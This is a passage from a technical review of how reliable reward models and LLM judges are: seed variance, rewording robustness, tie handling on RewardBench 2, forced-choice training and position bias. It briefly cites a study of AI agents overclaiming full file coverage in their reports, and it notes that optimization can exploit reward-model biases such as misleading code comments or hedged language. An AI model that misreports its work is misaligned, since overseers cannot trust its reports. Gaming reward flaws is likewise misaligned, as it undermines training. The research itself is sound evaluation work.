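where ρ is the correlation between their gaps. Disagreement on 19% to 22% of pairs implies a ρ of about 0.77 to 0.83. It follows that only 35% to 42% of the gaps are wide enough to exceed the 95% threshold for seed error. For models that share a pretraining seed, the share is 54% to 68%. The remaining gaps still contain some information, since the models agree on the order far more often than chance, but no single one of them establishes a difference.

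Picking the highest-scoring response makes the error worse, because a response can win by being better or because the model overrates it. When the largest summarization reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they gave their picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a randomly chosen summary. Reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the same picks 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain showed up only in the scores of the model that made the pick.

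Reward models also disagreed more as RLHF went on. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the model in training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Seed error measured before RLHF will therefore underestimate the error on responses the model produces later in training.

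These models were small by current standards. The later ten-head study adds the size of the error in points and shows how strongly it depends on the task, but it doesn't replace the experiment, because it varied much less.

Neither study varied the preference data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic did so in 2022 by training two reward models on separate parts of one dataset and using only the first to train a language model. Both reward models gave the language model higher scores as training went on, but the first model's scores rose faster. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores probably understates the error in the first model's scores.

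### Changing the words and keeping the ranking

Rewording the text tests whether a single reward model is consistent with itself. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the RewardBench pairs and tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of late 2024. Most of the transformations change both responses in the same way. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses might make each slightly worse, but the better one should still score higher, and the benchmark measures how often it does.

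| Transformation | Skywork-Reward (8B) | InternLM2 (20B) | Skywork-Critic (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Typing errors | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
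| Misleading comments (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The look-alike letters are the clearest example of a change that people cannot see. They replace ordinary letters with characters such as the Cyrillic "е", which looks the same on a screen but has a different code. Accuracy fell almost to chance, including for the 70-billion-parameter model. Such text is rare in practice, so the paraphrase row is more relevant to everyday use. The drop of 8 to 16 points there means that a sizable minority of the gaps depended on the particular words.

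Part of the drop may be justified, because the rewording sometimes changed the meaning. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Another transformation turned the text into speech and back, which changed "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark", an error that should lower the score.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the robot's behavior the same and changing only the wording of its goal. Models scored the robot's progress toward the goal in a recording from 1 to 5. One goal, for instance, was changed from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models screened the paraphrases for changes in meaning, and in a sample of 210 they caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged.

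Each recording had about nine wordings. When these differed only in word choice, two models trained specifically as reward models gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5) in 3% of cases. When the wordings described the result instead of the action, they did so in 9% and 11% of cases. General-purpose models did worse on these harder wordings. GPT-5.1 gave both failing and passing scores in 30% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 61%. Training on the task evidently helped a lot, but it is not known whether the same holds for reward models that score text.

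### Testing for a loss of confidence

Accuracy changes only when the score gap changes sign, so a gap that shrinks from 3 to 0.1 has no effect on it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, used a finer measure, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better response. They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs, with ten kinds of perturbation. Five altered the prompt, for example with typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the responses, for example with synonyms, Markdown formatting or a translation into another language.

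For each pair, they subtracted the probability after the perturbation from the probability before it. They then randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times and counted how often the average drop was at least as large as the real one. If this happens rarely, the real drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

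On the Chat prompts, 21 of the 26 models failed the audit. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms did so for 20. Changes to the prompt had less effect, though an irrelevant link lowered the confidence of 13 models. One of those 13, GRM-Llama3-8B, had stayed at 90% accuracy when Wu and colleagues added a link. The two studies used different prompts, but this contrast is what one would expect if score gaps shrink without changing sign.

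A model can pass the audit even if its gaps are unstable, because the test checks only for an average drop. If rewording widened half of the gaps by 2 points and narrowed the other half by 2, the average change could be close to zero and the model would pass, despite the large measurement error. The effect size also doesn't show how many points a gap moved, since a tiny drop in every pair produces a large effect size.

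### Which gaps exceed the error

The seed error is largest in open-ended conversation, at around 3 points in the ten-head study. By the rough calculation above, only about two in five score gaps between responses from the same model exceed it. Ordinary rewording also lowers the models' confidence. A small lead in a chat comparison is best read as a slight reason to prefer the higher-scoring response.

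The evidence is less clear for safety prompts, where the better response may be a refusal. The seed threshold is 2.4 points, and Zang and colleagues found that models were about as fragile on these prompts as in chat. One of the models, FsfairX, held up well on code but badly on safety. But a conventional reward model that Wu and colleagues trained lost 9 points of accuracy on Safety, less than on any other part of their benchmark, compared with 15 on Chat.

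Math and code have by far the smallest seed error, and the audit found few problems there. But the same reward model from Wu and colleagues lost the most accuracy on Reasoning, almost 21 points. The two results are compatible because the studies made different changes. The Reasoning average includes changes aimed at math and code, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one. The audit used changes such as typing errors and synonyms, which leave the main evidence of correctness in place.

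The seed studies miss biases that all copies of a model share, such as a preference for one answer format. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, and the incorrect one always uses the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the incorrect ones, and nine of the ten models became less accurate. Models from several developers had apparently learned to reward the box. Ten copies of such a model with different seeds would agree closely on these pairs, and the small variance in their score gaps would be easy to mistake for precision.

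In a dialogue example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Researchers have tried averaging scores over seeds, but this doesn't remove an error that all the models make. Comparing seeds can show that a gap in scores is unreliable, but a gap that appears with every seed may still come from a preference that the models share and people don't.

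## Do reward models give equal scores to equally good answers?

Changing a seed or rewording a response only shows how much scores move when nothing important has changed. To test how reward models score answers that differ in substance but are equally good, researchers can use questions with several correct answers. For example, red and green are equally good replies to "Name a color of the rainbow", so a reward model should score them about the same, and both well above brown.

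### The Ties questions in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, wrote 102 questions of this kind, with some help from AI models. The questions make up the "Ties" part of their benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each comes with one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. A reward model's scores for these answers face two checks:

- **Accuracy:** the lowest-scoring correct answer must beat the highest-scoring wrong answer.
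- **Margin:** the gap between those two answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

The Ties score is 0.6 times the share of questions that pass the accuracy check plus 0.4 times the share that pass the margin check.

Suppose a model gives red 5, green 4 and blue 3, and its highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.5. Blue scores 2.5 points above the wrong answer, which is more than the 2-point gap between red and blue, so the model passes both checks. If the wrong answer had scored 1.5, the model would have passed only the accuracy check.

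Malik and colleagues added the margin check with training in mind. Favoring one correct answer over another would make a model's answers less varied, so they want the reward for doing that to be smaller than the reward for becoming correct.

The margin check still allows large gaps between equally good answers. In the passing example, red leads blue by 2 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means raters would choose red 88% of the time. The check is also harder to pass on questions with more correct answers. If the errors are normally distributed, the scores of two equally good answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest scores among seven differ by 2.7.

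Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores range from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall result, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 81.2 on Ties. Ties is one of six equally weighted parts of the benchmark, and the margin check makes up only a fifteenth of the overall score. A model can therefore lead the benchmark while often giving correct answers widely different scores.

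### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues used the same questions but compared the answers in pairs, which let them measure two kinds of error separately. They write u for the true quality of a response, r for its score and ε for a tolerance, below which a score gap counts as a tie. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, they define:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b) )

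specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b) )

Neither number is informative alone. A scorer that gave every response a 7 would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability.

Their question about Wimbledon winners in 2019 comes with six correct names and two wrong ones. The reward model ArmoRM gave these scores:

| Answer | Won a title that year | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
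| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

Six correct and two wrong answers make 12 unequal pairs. At a tolerance of 0.008, a correct name must score above 0.043 to beat Sock and above 0.039 to beat Hingis. Three names meet the first threshold and four meet the second, so discriminative ability is 7/12, or 58.3%. The other 16 pairs are equal, 15 between correct names and one between the wrong names. Only three of these have gaps within the tolerance (Strýcová and Hsieh, Farah and Cabal, Sock and Hingis), so specificity is 3/16, or about 19%. Raising the tolerance to 0.02 would increase specificity to 50% but cut discriminative ability to 33%.

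Another reward model, Skywork V1, did better on this question, with a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% at a tolerance of 3. But it gave correct names very different scores. Djokovic got −1.3 and Farah got −19.3, which put Farah below Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8. Taken literally, the 18-point gap means that raters would choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons.

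### How a perfect ranking can still separate equal answers

Viswanathan and colleagues also show mathematically that a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still give different scores to equally good responses. They assume that quality u is a whole number and that the score is

r = s · u + d + η

Here s is the number of points that one step of quality adds, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is an error equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2.

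1. Two responses of different quality are at least one step apart, which is worth at least s points. Their errors always differ by less than s, so the better response always scores higher. With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 100%.
2. For two equally good responses, s · u and d cancel, and the gap is just the difference between the errors. Two errors from a continuous range almost never match exactly, so with no tolerance specificity is 0%.
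3. Now let the tolerance be e steps, with e between 0 and 1. The difference between two such errors, also measured in steps, exceeds any value c between 0 and 1 with probability (1 − c)²/2. A gap between equally good responses can exceed e in either direction, so the probability that it does is (1 − e)². Specificity is 1 − (1 − e)², which equals e(2 − e).
4. If one response is a single step better, the average gap is one step. The gap falls short of e only if the errors reduce it by more than 1 − e, which has probability e²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − e²/2.
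5. The average of the two measures is 1/2 + e − 3e²/4. It peaks at e = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance, in steps of quality | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The limit of 5/6 depends on the errors being as large as they can be without changing the ranking. If they ranged only from −s/4 to s/4, equal responses would score less than half a step apart and unequal ones more than half a step apart, so a tolerance of half a step would classify every pair correctly.

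The limit also comes from judging each pair by the gap between its two scores. In this model, scores from different quality levels never overlap, so anyone who knew the boundaries between levels could sort the responses perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose grouping scores into classes.

A model can rank answers well and still handle ties badly even when its errors are unbounded. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and one step of quality raises the score by 4σ, the model correctly ranks 99.8% of pairs whose answers are one step apart. Yet in 78% of pairs whose answers are equally good, it gives scores that differ by more than a tenth of a step.

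### Results for four reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each question to compare models with different scales. They treated two scores as tied if the gap between them was within 10% of the spread of scores for that question. They counted all correct answers to a question as equal in quality, and did the same for wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of questions that passed the benchmark's own checks.

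| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Passed accuracy check | Passed margin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

All four models separated more than half of the pairs that were supposed to be equal. Skywork V1 almost never ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. Yet on 47% of the questions, it passed the accuracy check and failed the margin check. On those questions, the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct answers was at least as large as the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

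These figures are close to the theoretical worst case. If there are two quality levels and the errors are as large as they can be without changing the ranking, the scores for a question cover about two steps, so a tolerance of 10% of the spread is about 0.2 steps. The formulas then predict a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%. The comparison is rough, because a few answers won't cover the whole range and real errors may not be uniform, but it suggests that the models' errors on equally good answers are nearly as large as they could be without often changing the ranking.

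How much this affects overall accuracy depends on how many pairs are equal. Viswanathan and colleagues show that accuracy over all pairs is specificity times the share of equal pairs, plus discriminative ability times the share of unequal pairs. Skywork V1's accuracy would be 89% if 18% of pairs were equal, as in the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, and 69% if 53% were equal, as in the English–German translations. A benchmark that excludes equal pairs would give 99% in both cases.

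### Are the correct answers really equal?

Viswanathan and colleagues infer that two answers are equally good if both are correct, without having people vote on the pairs. They argue that any average human preference between such answers usually reflects personal context, different readings of the question or bias. But many people who ask for a Wimbledon winner probably have the singles champions in mind. For them, Djokovic is a better answer than Farah, so a higher score for Djokovic from a reward model that has learned this is not an error.

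That objection can explain only small gaps. If 90% of people preferred Djokovic, the matching gap would be 2.2 points, but the actual gap was 18. The objection also can't explain why Skywork V1 gave Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. They won the women's doubles together, so it is hard to see why either would be a better answer than the other, let alone by 6.5 points.

Treating all wrong answers as equal is more doubtful. If the question asks for a color of the rainbow, most people would probably say that "pink" is less wrong than "Tuesday", which isn't a color at all. A reward model that scores "pink" higher loses specificity. The published figures combine pairs of correct answers with pairs of wrong ones, so they probably overstate how often the models give different scores to answers that people would call equal.

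A reward model may also score correct answers unequally because it lacks the relevant facts. If its training data included little about Farah, a low score could reflect uncertainty about whether he won. The gap would still be an error, but fixing it would take better factual knowledge rather than training on ties. Some results from Malik and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained reward models from different language models on the same preference data, and the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.4 on Ties, compared with 88.3 for the best one built on the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger models usually have more factual knowledge. But size isn't the only influence, since a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 87.6. The Ties score also combines the two checks, so the larger Llama model's higher score could come mostly from ranking correct answers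 above wrong ones.

The 10% tolerance also affects the results. Viswanathan and colleagues chose it because it gave the unmodified reward models their best average in most settings, so it doesn't put those models at a disadvantage. But the size of the gap it allows depends on which wrong answers are included. Adding one absurd answer with a very low score would widen the spread for that question, and some gaps between correct answers would then count as ties even though the correct answers' scores hadn't changed.

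Finally, two levels of quality are a reasonable description of answers to a factual question, but the quality of an essay or a piece of advice may vary continuously, as in Luce's example of the coffee cups. In that case, no two responses are exactly equal and specificity can't be measured. The 102 questions also call for short answers, so the percentages can't be applied to long replies in conversation.

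For some uses, giving different scores to equally correct answers does little harm. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. The models' overall benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, but their Ties scores were less predictive. One likely reason is that an arbitrary choice between two correct answers is still correct.

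### What forced choices teach a reward model

Most preference data come from raters who had to choose a winner. If they break ties at random and there is enough data, a reward model still learns to score equal responses the same. Liu and colleagues show what happens to the other gaps. If g is the true gap and θ is the tie parameter from the 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap that a conventional model learns is

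g + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)) ]

The added term is zero when g is zero. Otherwise it has the opposite sign to g and shrinks the gap. At θ = 2, for example, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.90.

Real datasets are limited, and most pairs have only a few votes. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which always falls as the gap widens, so a single forced vote on a tied pair pushes the two scores apart. These pushes tend to cancel over many pairs, but not completely. If a feature distinguishes the responses in n tied pairs and raters choose at random, the weight the model learns for it will typically be off by about 2/√n. That is 0.02 for a feature in 10,000 such pairs and 0.2 for one in 100. These errors should therefore be largest for rare features, such as the name of a doubles player.

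Raters may also break ties by habit. If people with no real preference pick the longer response 60% of the time, the model will learn a score gap of 0.41 in favor of length, and more data will only make its estimate of that gap more precise. The model can't distinguish this habit from a real preference. Viswanathan and colleagues built a similar bias toward hedged language into one of their training sets to see how optimization would exploit it.

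Some developers leave weak preferences out of training. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of a response and then scores it from 0 to 10. When it dropped the comparisons in which raters had expressed the weakest preferences, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 70.7% to 72.9%. But those benchmarks contain only pairs with a designated better response, so they don't measure how the change affected ties. Dropping weak preferences removes some noisy labels, but it also removes the examples that could teach a model when to give two responses similar scores.

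The same study shows that a training objective can keep widening the gap between two responses' scores even when the model already ranks them correctly. In one variant, Song and colleagues gave the model a larger reward the further it scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The scores spread further and further apart until training collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to the combination of this reward with their training algorithm, which rescales rewards within each group of samples. Variants that rewarded only the correct order, or a fixed margin, were more stable.

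### Reward models that do produce ties

The generative reward model from Song and colleagues gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two sampled scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. The 32-billion-parameter version's average accuracy rose from 77.2% with one score to 81.4% with eight. Many of the original ties were therefore between responses that the model could partly tell apart.

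Averaging would also remove most exact ties, but that doesn't necessarily make the model worse at recognizing equally good responses. If the errors are independent, averaging eight scores makes the random error about 2.8 times smaller, which brings the scores of equally good responses closer together. Specificity would fall at zero tolerance but could rise at a tolerance suited to the scale.

Tie rates vary even more among video reward models. The nine in *IsoVRBench* tied on 0% to 61% of pairs, depending largely on how many different scores they produce. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 distinct scores and rarely tied, while LiFT produced only ten and tied most often. People can see the difference in most of these pairs, so the ties are usually errors. When LiFT scored one clip higher, it was right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. Its many ties came from its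 coarse scale and are not evidence that it can recognize equal quality.

One of the benchmark's side experiments comes closer to testing pairs that people have judged equal. For some pairs, the researchers kept 8 or 12 frames of a clip and had the video generator recreate the motion between them. Raters could see that the motion was worse, but when they compared single frames from 45 of these pairs, taken where the two clips differed most, they called 41 of the frame pairs equal. PickScore scores frames independently, so it can't directly measure motion. It still gave the original clip a higher score in 68.3% of 1,000 such pairs, far more often than chance would explain. The scores alone don't show whether PickScore detected a real flaw that people missed or favored some harmless feature of the original frames. A real flaw is possible because the recreated frames had gone through 30 steps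 of refinement and the originals 50.

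## Are LLM judges repeatable, and do they recognize ties?

Unlike most reward models, an LLM judge can score the same response differently from one run to the next, because it samples the words of its verdict. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable next word. A judge's instructions can also allow it to call two responses equal, an option most reward models lack.

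### Running the same comparison again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions. Each question came with two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges compared each pair 50 times and separately scored each answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts on a pair that differ from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%.

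Few pairs had a flip rate close to that average. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three pairs in ten never flipped. But each judge had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%, and one pair reached 56%. A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie. The flip rate also understates how often two single runs disagree. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will disagree 32% of the time. On Yagubyan's pairs, two runs would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time.

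Averaged over 50 trials, the pointwise scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging produces winners even when the judge's own scores do not differ meaningfully.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The significance test checked only whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 questions, so gaps in opposite directions canceled out. A single score had a random error of about 0.6 points (one standard deviation), which shrinks to about 0.08 in an average of 50. Noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 between two such averages. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so the judges probably did have slight, stable preferences on some pairs. Someone who scored each answer only once would have missed them, because two single scores have to differ by about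 1.7 points to exceed the random error.

Both judges are old by 2026 standards, and 29 questions is a small sample. Yagubyan also deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the flip rate on ordinary pairs would probably be lower. The order of the two answers was random in each trial, so the flip rate mixes sampling noise with position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate close to 50% even with no sampling noise.

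Setting the temperature to 0 helps separate sampling noise from position bias, since it removes most of the noise and leaves the bias in place. In ten more trials per pair at this setting, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, so most of its flips came from sampling. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and its rate on one question stayed at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the model. If the order of the answers was still random, position bias would explain them at least as well.

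In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same two answers, in the same order, ten times for each of 50 prompts at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time on average, which works out to 6.4% across all 50. So temperature 0 doesn't make a commercial model fully repeatable, even when the input is identical.

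Judges can be more consistent when the task has clear categories. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to read reports by AI agents that had not covered all their assigned files. The judge classified each report by whether it admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. Over eight runs on each of 774 cases, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This figure probably overstates how repeatable the same model would be when choosing between two similarly good answers, because here it only had to classify what each report contained.

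### Swapping the order

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures sampling noise and position bias separately. Its judges repeated each comparison in the same order and then made it with the two responses swapped. The results for five of them, on the benchmarks MT-Bench and JudgeBench, were:

| Judge | MT-Bench: run differs from majority | MT-Bench: swap changes verdict | JudgeBench: run differs from majority | JudgeBench: swap changes verdict |
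|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 11.4% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 12.7% | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 36.7% |

Sampling noise would change some verdicts even without swapping the order of the responses. Two runs can disagree at most twice as often as a single run differs from the majority. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, this limits disagreement from noise to 4.2%, so noise alone could account for all the changes after a swap. For GPT-5.4 the limit is 7%, but swapping changed 11.4% of verdicts, which points to position bias.

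Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable of the five judges on MT-Bench and also the most sensitive to the order of the answers. Repeating its comparisons in one order would not have revealed this sensitivity, because the model made the same order-dependent choice almost every time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that more accurate judges had less position bias. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for several releases of MiniMax-M2. Across eight judges, accuracy and the share of verdicts changed had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that changes 32% of its verdicts can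 therefore be right at most 84% of the time, averaged over both orders. Yang and colleagues also found that adding harmless padding to responses swayed 55% of the smallest model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

Yagubyan also reports position bias, based on GPT-4o-mini favoring answer A on 21 of 29 questions. However, the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, which are not always the same when the order is random. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model's answers.

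Some researchers count a pair of outputs as a tie when a judge's choice changes with the order in which they are shown. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, asking each which of two passages better answers a search query. People had graded one passage in every pair as more relevant, so there were no true ties, but the models' choices still changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

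Pairs came out as ties more often when their human grades were closer together. But nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one also came out as ties. In about three quarters of all contradictory pairs, the model gave its answer a probability above 95% in both orders. A contradiction shows that the judge has no consistent preference between the two texts, which is weak evidence that they are equally good. The models were small, and the table above suggests that the best judges of 2026 would contradict themselves much less often.

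### What a reliability coefficient can show

Researchers often summarize a judge's repeatability as a reliability coefficient, the share of score variation that isn't error. Yagubyan reports 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and calls the first "poor to moderate". But the answers all came from good models and scored above 9 out of 10 on average, so there was little real variation in quality to detect. The same judges would have had higher coefficients on a mix of good and bad answers.

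*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a more elaborate coefficient. Seven judges scored responses under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. A statistical model then estimated each response's underlying quality and how uncertain that estimate was. The coefficient, called marginal reliability, is

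variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average squared uncertainty)

The paper treats a value above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

The paper's own results make that reading doubtful. GPT-4o's coefficient was 0.92 when it rated the relevance of summaries but only 0.48 when it rated whether chat replies were understandable. All seven judges fell between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, which suggests that the cause was the task or the replies. The rating scale also mattered. For the naturalness of chat replies, GPT-4o's coefficient was 0.57 on a three-point scale, which is unfit by the 0.7 rule, and 0.95 on a five-point scale, which is excellent.

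Zhu makes a related objection to the rule, that the coefficient depends on how much the responses vary. KR-20 also depends on this variation and, as described earlier, barely differed between Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and error-free ones. Because all the verdicts come from one judge using one prompt, KR-20 can't separate the judge's errors from real differences between responses and between checklist items.

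Errors can even raise the coefficient. If Haiku's errors had been scattered at random over Zhu's checklists, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. The actual errors clustered within certain responses and questions, which made the checklist items agree more and brought the value back up to 0.522. In simulation, a judge with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient as one with a 10% rate (0.457 against 0.451), because the first judge scored a more varied set of responses. Zhu grants that varying the prompt, as the seven-judge study did, reveals something about the judge, but whether a judge meets a fixed cutoff still depends partly on the test set.

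Zhu recommends reporting four things:

- how varied the test responses are, along with the number of responses, questions and checklist items
- every coefficient next to the value that error-free labels would produce
- the dependability index, another common coefficient, without comparing it to an accuracy rate (it came out at only 0.54 to 0.68 for error-free labels)
- how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an item, overall and for each line of the checklist

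The last of these is the only one that describes the judge directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu could easily get error-free labels because he built the answers from known parts. Developers without such labels can reword the judge's instructions several times and report how much the scores vary.

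For comparing two responses, the error in points is more useful than the error as a share of the variation in scores. The 1.7-point threshold follows directly from Yagubyan's 0.6-point error, which wouldn't change just because the test set was more varied.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge whose scores are repeatable can still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small local models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't affect comparisons between responses, but the low correlation shows that the model also ranked the responses very differently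 from the human raters. The nine raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human scores can't explain the difference.

Larger studies find the same pattern. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds that nine of twelve judges scoring essays needed only one run to reach a reliability of 0.80, while the other three needed two. But each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature barely affected this. Repeating the scoring gives a more precise estimate of the judge's typical score, which still includes its bias.

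In the seven-judge study, image judges had some of the highest marginal reliabilities, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero.

### Ties from a coarse scale

Whether a judge ties too many pairs or too few depends largely on the format. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models score responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, even the most stable models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Some models gave the worse response in each pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the better one higher.

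Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences, using a five-point scale and a ten-point scale. The results for two of the models were:

| Judge and scale | Tied | Preferred response higher | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 42.5% | 50.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 27.1% | 61.2% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 69.0% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
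| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 33.8% | 34.3% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both models. Llama's correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4, so Llama could detect differences that the shorter scale was too coarse to show. InternLM's correct and wrong orderings both rose by about 18 points, so its additional verdicts were no better than chance. A developer who looked only at the tie rate would have mistaken this for an improvement.

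Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5 shows that a strong judge can often pick the better of two outputs by comparing them directly, even when it gives both the same score separately. Among the 7,000 pairs described earlier, when GPT-5's pointwise scores tied but its pairwise verdict did not, the verdict was right 78.5% of the time. These verdicts were right for 66.3% of pairs whose labels were close and 94.1% of pairs whose labels were far apart.

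"Right" here means agreeing with the dataset's reference labels, which are scores between 0 and 1. Landesberg used these labels unchanged and didn't collect new human votes. As an estimate of GPT-5's agreement with people, 78.5% is too high if the labels reflect GPT-5's own preferences, and could be too low if they are noisy.

### Ties that judges fail to call

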